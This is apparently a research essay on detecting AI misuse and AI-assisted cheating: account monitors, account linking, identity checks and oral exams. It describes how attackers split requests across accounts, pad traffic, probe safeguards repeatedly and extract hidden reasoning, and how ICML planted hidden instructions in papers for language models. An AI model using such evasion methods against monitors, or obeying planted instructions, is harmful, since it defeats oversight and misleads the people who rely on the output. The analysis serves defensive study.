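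The monitor also caught many ordinary attempts to talk the model out of its rules, because the attackers reused variants of the same approach across accounts. A new account would have helped them only if they had also invented a new approach.

The advantage over a standard monitor shrank as innocent traffic grew. The 66% recall comes from a test with 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, at a false positive rate of 1.47%. At that rate, about 400 of 27,200 innocent conversations would be wrongly refused. On a real service, the share of harmful conversations is probably much lower than in the test.

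Attackers can also defeat a monitor that remembers past requests by padding, which means mixing many harmless requests with the few that matter. In the 2025 study, padding considerably raised the false positive rates of all the monitors. It shouldn't help under the ideal calculation above, because a request that everyone is equally likely to make doesn't change the odds. It helps in practice because the monitor's score for each request is uncertain, and over hundreds of requests a few innocent users will look suspicious by chance.

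Brown and colleagues found that attackers got more correct answers to refused questions when they divided the questions into more parts. But each additional part gives an account-level monitor another piece of evidence, so users who want to leave less evidence have to accept worse answers.

A company can also get more evidence from each step. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small classifier to read a model's internal activity while it works. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in hacking-related transcripts, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read only the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of innocent transcripts. The classifier ran on one additional chip and slowed the model's output by 0.6%. Better evidence makes splitting less effective, but it doesn't show which accounts belong together.

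### Finding accounts that belong together

AI companies link accounts to the same user mainly through payment details, devices and network addresses. This can fail even in the most serious cases, as when OpenAI missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Professional operators also disguise all three, so companies can link their accounts only by the requests they send.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how much a company can learn from requests alone. The study replaced some users in a large public log of chatbot conversations with 50 linked accounts collecting answers to train another model. Detectors that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, while those that judged each account separately caught almost none. When the linked accounts mixed in ordinary requests, the best detector still caught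 the campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks.

These detectors would work poorly on a real service. The linked accounts made up at least 14% of the accounts under observation, and Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5% or less. Even if Claude had only a million accounts, the 3,500 in Alibaba's campaign would have been 0.35% of them.

Innocent groups also behave alike, for example when a class works on the same homework. This limits any detector that relies on requests. Suppose that innocent groups that look exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks. A detector that catches the campaign with probability r also goes off for these groups with probability r, so it raises a false alarm in at least πr of innocent weeks. If the company accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, then

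r ≤ α/π

If such a group appears every other week and the company accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, the company can catch the campaign in at most 2% of weeks. An operator that forwards real customers' requests, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing, may come close to this worst case. Honest companies that test a model from several accounts set off one of Khilar's detectors about 80% of the time, as often as the campaigns did.

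However, a small model learned at most 42% as much from campaigns that escaped all the detectors as from a detectable campaign. That result comes from one model and one mathematics test, and it applies only to skills the model didn't already have. When a model only needed to learn how to present its answers, evading detection didn't reduce how much it learned.

Comparing requests is most useful for finding more of a campaign's accounts once the company has linked some of them. When Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts, this method recovered 96% to 100% of the total. These results are optimistic because Khilar knew the campaign's size and chose the cutoffs using the test data. But they suggest that one careless payment could expose much of a network.

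A company can also test a suspected link. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work. But it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time, and it took about three months.

The prospects are much worse when accounts can't be linked at all. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that three requests from three unconnected accounts look the same whether one attacker combines the answers or three strangers use one each, so no analysis of the requests can tell the two apart.

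One study tested a range of defenses on 91 harmful tasks, allowing each defense to block at most 1% of innocent requests for the same kinds of help. On unfamiliar types of task, where such innocent requests were common, every defense within that limit let attackers complete at least 99% of the tasks on the first attempt and all of them on the second.

In the same calculations, if honest customers use accounts that the company recognizes and attackers always arrive as newcomers, an ideal defense can stop every attacker who tries only once by blocking about 0.8% of honest requests for similar help. If honest customers also look like newcomers, it has to block 17.5% of those requests. Even when the company recognizes honest customers' accounts, attackers succeed 37% of the time if they can try twice and 92% of the time if they can try 16 times. A company therefore gains a lot from making it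 harder both to create new identities and to try repeatedly.

### Checking who the user is

Identity checks make it harder to evade monitoring by opening new accounts. When Anthropic detects signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Limiting checks to suspicious accounts spares most users the inconvenience, but a check can then happen only after monitoring has flagged the account.

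There seem to be no public figures on how many misusers these checks stop, but the cases of failure are clearer. The operator of the biology research platform came back under new identities. Others avoid creating an identity. In an investigation of data theft and extortion, Anthropic found that an attacker had spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. The company that owned the key might have passed any identity check.

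An identity check can still be worthwhile if it makes evasion expensive enough. If a false identity that passes the check costs $20, replacing 5,000 banned accounts costs $100,000. Many small scams couldn't afford that, but a large technology company easily could.

Trusted access goes further by requiring users to show who they are and what they need before they get a risky capability. Anthropic argues for it in biology because the same request can serve medicine or a weapon. In two of its cases, researchers used Claude to redesign toxins for what they described as mainly medical purposes. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through because the company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons of mass destruction. A stricter classifier would have blocked research on new painkillers as well.

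The same approach could help in cybersecurity, where a tester could prove once that a client has given permission, instead of trying to persuade the model in every conversation. Honest users would then have less reason to disguise their requests, and anyone who still disguised theirs would stand out more.

There is little evidence that trusted access works. Anthropic says that seven Chinese AI developers tried to copy its generally available models, but that it has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricted access probably explains much of the difference, although Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects.

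A misuser has to deceive the people who approve applications, take over an approved account or find an approved user who will share access to defeat trusted access. A genuine researcher with a dangerous project may not need to deceive anyone about their identity. One of the virus researchers in Anthropic's cases worked in what the company called a credible institutional context. An AI company therefore has to review the project as well as the applicant's employer, and keep monitoring people after it approves them.

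### Keeping records, warning others and protecting outputs

Minimum storage periods give investigators records to read if a suspicion arises later. The biology platform's developers left such records by using ordinary accounts, but its researchers avoided leaving them by using services with zero data retention. A storage rule works better when it covers every route to a model. Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models does this, apart from a temporary exception. Users outside that exception can avoid storage only by using a weaker model, and they lose more capability as the gap between the models widens.

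Companies can also warn one another. Anthropic shared its findings on the fake dating apps with the other AI companies whose models the studio used, and with Apple and Google. If all of them act, the studio has to replace its chat model, image model and place in the app stores at the same time, whereas Anthropic alone could have taken away only the chat model.

The biology platform's operator was back online within days, even though Anthropic had informed other AI companies and governments. Nobody outside these companies can tell whether cooperation by some of them prolonged the interruption, or how much longer it would have lasted if more had cooperated.

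Warnings can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly suspends someone, that person could lose access to several services at once and not know which company to appeal to. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing technical evidence, such as the addresses of servers used in a fraud, and by doing their own investigation before banning anyone.

A company that changes its model's output for everyone doesn't have to detect misusers. Claude, for example, now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training another model. Users who want to copthe model have to use this poorer material or find a way around the restriction.

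Some users have found ways to extract a model's full reasoning when the company hides it. According to Anthropic, one developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered full reasoning another way, and Anthropic has since restricted how new API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation. These measures also affect honest customers, who can't read the full reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong, and developers, who have less control over their own software.

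### Should companies publish their detection rules?

If a company published all its thresholds, people misusing the service could stay just below them. But keeping the rules secret offers only limited protection, because users learn from which requests get through. Sun and colleagues simulated attackers who saw only whether the service allowed or blocked each request. Attackers who adjusted their approach in response succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for those who kept to one approach.

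Repeated attempts can also defeat a good safeguard, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers with ten attempts could get past leading models' defenses against malicious instructions about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a defense that stops 93% of them would produce that result, since the chance of stopping all ten would be 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%.

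Testing what a detector catches takes less work with AI. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognized its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer did. Each new detection rule used to gain security companies weeks or months, because attackers had to rewrite their tools by hand. A rule for detecting misuse of AI could also stop working quickly if misusers have software rewrite their requests.

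Companies can give misusers less to learn from by limiting repeated attempts, or by waiting to ban accounts until they have identified the whole network. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. An operator who loses every account at once can't easily tell which one led to the network's discovery. But the misuse continues until the ban, so waiting isn't suitable when somebody may be in immediate danger.

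It seems sensible for AI companies to publish what their rules forbid, what can trigger an identity check, how long they store conversations and how to appeal. This information is of little use to misusers, but honest users who lack it may avoid harmless subjects, just as some TikTok users replace words that no platform has restricted. Exact thresholds and the details of current classifiers, however, are more useful to misusers than to anyone else.

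Independent testers do need those details. One detector caught 85% of campaigns before Khilar added padding. With padding, it caught 21% to 24%, and none on later data. Another attack began slowly, so the detector came to classify the campaign as part of normal traffic. This reduced the best detector's catch rate from 98% to 32%. A company that tested only simple campaigns would have trusted both detectors.

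A realistic test would give skilled people the monitor's design and several weeks to defeat it, then measure how much useful help they still got. Recall alone can mislead. If every campaign learns to evade the monitor, but only by giving up 58% of what it would have gained, recall is zero even though the monitor has prevented most of the benefit to misusers.

### Privacy, wrongful suspensions and lost users

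Most of these designs work better when the company knows more about its users, so their benefits come with a loss of privacy. In 2024 Anthropic published Clio, a system that groups conversations by subject and shows analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. This lets a company discover new kinds of misuse without staff reading conversations at random.

Clio was not built to stop misuse as it happens. Regrouping all earlier conversations for each new request would be too slow, according to Brown and colleagues, so their 2026 monitor adds new requests to existing groups. But when a group looks suspicious, a language model reads requests from several accounts together, including those of innocent people who happened to write something similar. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing instead leaves the content with the customer, which sacrifices human review.

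A monitor that combines everyone's requests creates another risk. Khilar warns that other people might be able to infer something about users' private requests from how the monitor behaves. A company that installs one to catch misuse should therefore also test what it reveals about those requests.

Linking accounts can cause wrongful suspensions as well as prevent misuse. Suppose ten colleagues share an office network and each makes two of the 20 suspicious requests in the first example. If the company treats them as one person, their requests raise the odds of misuse a million-fold, the same as for a misuser with ten accounts. The company could suspend all ten, and none of them could explain the pattern because none would know what the others had asked.

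Even a well-calibrated monitor leads to some wrongful suspensions. If the odds are 10 to 1 that a flagged user broke the rules, one suspension in 11 is wrong. This may be tolerable for a hobby account if appeals are quick, but a business that runs on the service could lose customers within hours. At those odds, an identity check or a temporary limit on risky requests is a better first response than a ban.

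Identity checks exclude people who have no accepted documents, such as some refugees, and people who fear the consequences of having their name linked to their questions. Suppose 5% of honest users can't or won't pass a check. A company with a million honest users would lose 50,000 of them by checking everyone, but about 100 by checking only the 2,000 who look suspicious. Those 100 may include a disproportionate number of journalists and migrants, who will face more checks than others if the company treats using a privacy tool or connecting from abroad as suspicious.

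Honest users can also choose to leave, for example when refusals interrupt ordinary science, as on the biology platform. They then lose access to a better model, and the company can no longer see the few dangerous projects among their work.

These drawbacks are easiest to justify for capabilities that people can't get elsewhere. If using the strongest model for hacking requires an identity check, a misuser may have no good substitute. But requiring identity documents from everyone who wants help with an email would burden honest people and barely slow scammers, who can use a private model.

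## Which designs work for those who see only the finished output?

Unlike an AI company, a teacher who suspects that AI wrote an essay can't link accounts or read prompts. Detectors and watermarks rely only on the finished text, which the student can change before handing it in. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) examined 55 policy documents, most from universities and nearly half British. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them and one required them. A school can instead check how students produced their work or whether they understand it, and 21 of the 55 documents mention such checks.

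### Records of the writing process

A draft history shows when a document changed, and some programs record much more. Mills's *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* describes one that reports how long the writer spent and replays the writing at high speed. The program also tries to label each passage as human-written, AI-generated, taken from another source or unverified.

The University of Florida (2025) tried such records in writing courses for engineering and the medical sciences. The syllabus told students what data the program would collect, and the university encouraged them to use the program but gave no points for doing so. The university reported that students' writing improved and that they felt more ownership of their work. But students with something to hide could leave the program off, so the pilot can't show how many of them the program would catch.

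The main weakness of a typing history is that people can type words they didn't compose. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) points out that keystroke timing looks much the same whether a person is composing or copying. Some products also imitate human typing, so a convincing history may soon prove little. Suppose 90% of honest students can show one. A convincing history then triples the odds that a student is honest if 30% of cheaters can also show one, but barely changes those odds if 80% can.

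The other 10% of honest students, who perhaps wrote on paper or in another program, have no record of how they wrote their essays. The school also collects every student's false starts and working hours to check a few suspicious essays.

### Asking students to explain their work

Two teachers at New York University noticed that many students who handed in good project analyses couldn't explain a single decision in them. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the oral exam they introduced in response. A voice AI questioned each student about their own project and then about a case from the course. Three language models graded the transcript independently, then read one another's assessments and revised their scores.

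| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
| Average length | 22 minutes | 30 minutes |
| More stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Examiner seemed fair | 33% | 56% |

The last three rows come from voluntary surveys that 62 of the 73 students answered. Between the two terms, the teachers made the AI ask fewer questions at once and replaced its voice, which was cloned from a professor's and which students had found aggressive.

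A human examiner would have needed about 13 hours for the first group's interviews and 19 for the second's. Grading by the three models cost less than a dollar per exam, and the voice AI cost $99 a month. For 1,000 students, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate a cost of about $3,400 with the AI and $25,000 with two human graders. Writing the questions and the grading guide took another four to eight hours.

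It is less certain that the grades were right. After reading one another's assessments, the models agreed perfectly on 74% of the scores in the first term and 86% in the second, but they could all make the same mistake. The instructor and an assistant also graded the first term's exams, more leniently than the models did. Nobody has yet compared the models' grades with those of experts who hadn't seen the models' grades.

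Students can adapt to an oral exam by rehearsing, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that a memorized answer breaks down after one or two follow-up questions. A student who prepares well enough to answer any follow-up has learned the material, which is the purpose of the exam. Live help from a second AI is a harder problem. The students took the exam at home and filmed themselves, and the teachers acknowledge that they could not detect a fluent student repeating someone else's answers from either the video or the transcript. Holding the exam in a supervised room would make this kind of cheating much harder, but students would lose the freedom to choose when to take it, which they liked most.

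The exam also sent students' voices to one company and their transcripts to three others. It can disadvantage people who stutter or think in a second language, and the teachers want a text version for those who can't use the voice format. But some students with anxiety found the AI less stressful than their usual exams.

Employers can question people in the same way. For example, a manager who doubts a report can ask its author to defend it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite a study by Jabarian and Henkel of 70,000 job applicants, in which interviews by a voice AI led to 12% more job offers and better retention. This suggests that such interviews can work on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether they expose applicants who used AI to write their applications.

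Supervised writing is the most familiar alternative. Bassett (2026) reports in *Does 'AI-watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?* that the Australian state of New South Wales moved in 2026 to ban take-home assignments for students in Year 12, the last year of school. Unsupervised work can conceal how students would perform without AI. In a randomized trial of nearly 1,000 secondary school students, cited by Ansari, those with unrestricted AI access did much better on mathematics practice problems but worse on an exam without AI in the same session.

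A timed exam without materials can't replace a project that takes weeks. Ansari found that universities are moving toward a mix of assessments, some that test what students can do alone and others that allow AI. A university then has to supervise only the first kind.

### How often does a school need to check?

Questioning every student about every essay would take too long, so a school could check a random sample. Suppose again that a student values an AI-written essay at 40 and the penalty for cheating at −100, and that a check always exposes cheating. If the school checks a share p of the essays, cheating is worth 40 − 100p to the student on average, which is negative when p is above 40%. With a penalty of −400, that threshold falls to 10%.

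If 200 students write five essays each and a check takes 15 minutes, checking 40% of the essays takes 100 hours of staff time and checking 10% takes 25. If students who are caught also lose all credit for the essay, cheating is worth 40 − 140p under the milder penalty, where p is the share of essays checked. The rates required to deter cheating then fall from 40% and 10% to about 29% and 9%.

This calculation comes from the theory of inspection games, which researchers developed for arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the theory. An inspector who can't check everything faces somebody who might gain by breaking a rule. Checking wastes the inspector's time if that person always complies, but the person gains by breaking the rule if the inspector never checks. In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random, each with a probability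 that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies this to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Passengers do equally well with or without a ticket when the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, just as 40 divided by 100 gives the school's 40%. Munich's figures roughly fit the formula, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who recognized the inspectors and avoided them.

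In this game, a harsher penalty may not reduce cheating. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that if a check lowers the inspector's payoff by k and catching a violation raises it by r, the share of people who break the rule settles at k/r. If k is 1 and r is 20, 5% of students cheat whether the penalty is 100 or 400, and the penalty changes only how often the teacher checks.

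A school can avoid this outcome by announcing a rate of checks and keeping to it even when it finds no cheating. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector who has a limited number of checks and commits to a random schedule. In the model, people obey the rule while any checks remain, but they can break it safely once the inspector has used the last one. Similarly, if a school promises three checks per student per term, a student who has had all three knows that the remaining essays won't be checked. The school can avoid this problem by drawing essays at random for each assignment, regardless of earlier checks.

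The draw also has to be random. When the New York teachers told their AI examiner to choose one of eight cases at random, it chose the same case in six of the first seven exams, so students could have told one another which case to expect. The teachers then used ordinary software to draw the case, and no case came up in more than 8 of the next term's 37 exams.

### When checks accuse honest people

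Severe penalties save staff time, but they are dangerous if checks can be wrong. Suppose 2% of honest students explain their essays so badly, perhaps from nerves, that the school concludes they cheated. Among 1,000 honest essays, checking 40% leads to eight wrongful penalties of 100, while checking 10% leads to two of 400. The penalties total 800 in both cases, but the severe ones may do more harm overall, since expulsion may end a student's career and repeating an essay takes only a weekend. If harm grows with the square of the penalty, the two severe mistakes do four times as much harm as the eight mild ones.

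*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models the choice between checking more often and punishing more harshly, assuming that harm to the wrongly accused grows faster than the penalty. An institution that doesn't bear this harm prefers few checks and the harshest penalty allowed. One that counts the harm checks more often and punishes less. When cheating becomes more tempting, the better response in the model is more checks, not harsher penalties. But once checks are frequent enough to deter cheating, adding more only produces more false accusations, and eventually honest people stop taking part.

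False accusations also weaken deterrence, because honest people can be punished too. If the school in the example wrongly accuses 2% of the honest students it checks, it has to check about 41% of essays instead of 40%. If it wrongly accuses 20%, it has to check 50%. A school can reduce these mistakes by holding a second conversation after a poor explanation, and punishing the student only if that goes badly too.

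### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested its reviewers by hiding instructions in the papers they reviewed (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The file contained an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer, the submitted review would contain both phrases.

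ICML acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It found 795 violations by 506 reviewers, and 51 of them had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML requires some authors to review in exchange for having their own papers considered. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the person reviewing in exchange for each paper had broken the rule.

These flags are much stronger evidence than an ordinary detector's score, because two particular phrases from such a long list are very unlikely to appear together by chance, and a person checked every flagged review. Agarwal and colleagues estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that even one of the reviews under the no-AI rule was wrongly flagged. But a flag shows only that the reviewer used AI at some point, not that the review was bad. The penalty also fell on any co-authors of the rejected papers.

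The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. The share must be higher among reviewers who had promised not to use AI, because the total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use it. In the organizers' trials, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. If they did the same during the review period, the 795 cases correspond to at most about 1,000 pasted reviews. Nobody knows how many more reviewers reworded the model's text.

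The test caught hundreds of people, although it was public for almost the entire review period and isn't difficult to get around, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Someone who pastes a review without reading it closely is probably also unlikely to look for a trap. Most of the warned writers in Tabach's experiment similarly pasted the chatbot's text almost unchanged.

Another large conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions later the same year, and some reviewers noticed them. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer describes rejecting a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. His suspicion was reasonable, since some authors do hide instructions to get favorable reviews from AI. He withdrew the rejection after finding instructions in a second paper and reading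 a discussion of them online. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed.

Auer objects that setting a trap treats reviewers as suspects and damages the trust that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, reports overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of pasted reviews. Both can be right, because a reviewer who follows the rules benefits from better reviews but may still resent the test.

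Organizers can make the test harder to notice. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) suggests having the model insert something the reviewer wouldn't suspect, such as an invented citation. But if the organizers miss the citation, the authors under review may waste time looking for a work that doesn't exist. A changed test will probably catch some experienced evaders for a while, but after that it will mostly catch careless people and newcomers.

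### Matching a text with stored outputs

To recognize reworded AI text, Krishna and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the AI company store everything its model writes and search that collection for passages with the same meaning as the text being checked. Rewording changes the words and their order but usually keeps the meaning, so this search can succeed where a detector or a watermark fails.

Unlike a watermark test, this search can find only text the company has kept, and a deleted chat may be gone before the essay reaches the teacher. It also finds nothing if the student used another company's model, a service with zero data retention, or a model running on a laptop.

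A match can also be misleading. If a student wrote an essay and asked a chatbot to correct the grammar, the company's collection would contain nearly the whole essay as an AI output. Chance matches also become more likely as the collection grows. If an unrelated essay had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given output, a search through ten billion outputs would produce ten false matches on average.

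The loss of privacy is large too, because the company would have to keep everyone's conversations to check a small number of essays. It would also have to stop a suspicious employer or jealous partner from using the search to find out what someone had asked.

### The price of admitting AI use

People have less reason to hide AI use when the rules allow it. Only 4 of the 55 documents in Ansari's sample ban AI by default, and 31 define categories of permitted use. ICML's *LLM Policy* has two rules, and the more permissive one let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish a review. The conference applied the stricter rule only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either, yet 506 of them broke it. Offering a choice therefore doesn't end hidden use, although there might have been more of it if the stricter rule had applied to everyone.

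People who are allowed to use AI must usually disclose what it did. In an engineering course in Argentina, students could use an AI tutor if they handed in the complete conversation. *The AI Tutor in Engineering Education* (2025) describes this requirement as a much more effective check than any detector. The requirement gives the teacher something useful to discuss with the student, but the teacher sees only the conversation that the student chooses to hand in.

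Many students don't complete the AI-use declarations their universities require, according to the limited evidence that Ansari reviewed. Some may forget or not know what counts as AI use, but others may fear losing marks if they are honest.

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this choice for people who publish on online platforms. Content with an AI label keeps only a fraction f of its value to viewers. A creator who hides AI use keeps the full value if the platform doesn't notice. If it does, the value falls to fk, where k is a further loss of trust, and the creator pays a penalty p. With content worth v and a detection rate of β, creators disclose when

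f ≥ (v(1 − β) − βp)/(v(1 − kβ))

Wu and colleagues illustrate the model with a detection rate of 60% and a k of 0.8. If the content is worth 1 and there is no penalty, creators disclose only if the content keeps at least 77% of its value when labeled. A penalty of 0.2 lowers this threshold to 54%, and one of 0.4 lowers it to 31%. A platform can therefore get more creators to disclose by punishing concealment or by making viewers less suspicious of labeled work.

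In the full model, requiring disclosure maximizes the platform's profit only when AI content is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. When AI content is very good, the platform earns more without the requirement because labels put viewers off. A disclosure rule always lowers creators' total profit. These results depend on the optimistic assumption that creators who used no AI can always clear themselves at no cost if the platform wrongly labels their work. The model also defines the best rule as the one most profitable for the platform, which may not be the best for viewers.

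People do lose trust in at least some settings when they learn that AI was involved. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which customers responded as well to a chatbot as to human sales staff until they learned it was a chatbot, and then bought much less. The evaluators in Almog's experiment also marked freelancers down for following an AI's advice. But other research that Wu and colleagues review found little or no loss of trust in some uses, such as voice cloning, and a weaker reaction when AI had assisted a person instead of replacing one.

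A teacher who wants honest declarations should therefore make sure permitted AI use doesn't lower the grade, for example by grading the essay before reading the declaration. An employer can approve a good AI tool and judge staff by the quality of their work. Employees who still hide their AI use are then more likely to be doing something that matters to the employer, such as pasting confidential data into an outside service.

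### Signed photographs, labeled fakes and harmful conduct

Platforms can mark synthetic content or ask people to sign authentic content, for example with a camera that adds a C2PA record to each photograph. Someone who wants to pass off a synthetic image as real has a reason to remove its mark, while a news photographer has good reason to keep a signature.

The drawback of signatures is that when they become common, real images without them look suspicious. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 images, of which 900 are real and 100 are fake, and nobody can forge a signature. If photographers sign 10% of the real images, 11% of the unsigned images are fake, barely more than the 10% among all images. If they sign 90%, 53% of the unsigned images are fake. A missing signature is then a useful warning, but it also casts suspicion on 90 real images, some of which may come from people with old phones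 or witnesses who can't safely reveal which device they used.

Signatures are also much less useful for text than for images, because a word processor can't establish who thought of the sentences, whereas a camera can record that it captured an image.

Often a platform doesn't need to know how somebody made a post. It can remove an intimate image shared without consent whether the image is a photograph or a fake. It can also close a network of accounts falsely presented as independent, whether people or AI wrote their comments. Rewording the comments doesn't help the network's operator, because the platform is judging what the accounts do together. The operator can make the accounts behave less alike, but that makes them less effective at promoting the same message.

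Journals and conferences could do something similar by judging reviews on their quality. Ansari considers this plausible but notes there has been little research on it. An editor who rejects empty or mistaken reviews doesn't have to prove that AI wrote them, and has no reason to punish someone who used AI to polish a careful one. But the editor needs time to recognize a bad review. Also, a reviewer who uploads a confidential paper to a chatbot breaks confidentiality even if the review is excellent.

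A platform that acts on conduct usually has to wait until the conduct is visible, and by then a scam may already have victims. Conduct also can't settle cases that depend entirely on where the content came from. If a video shows a politician taking a bribe the day before an election, the platform has to find out whether the event happened, and the posting account's behavior may not help.
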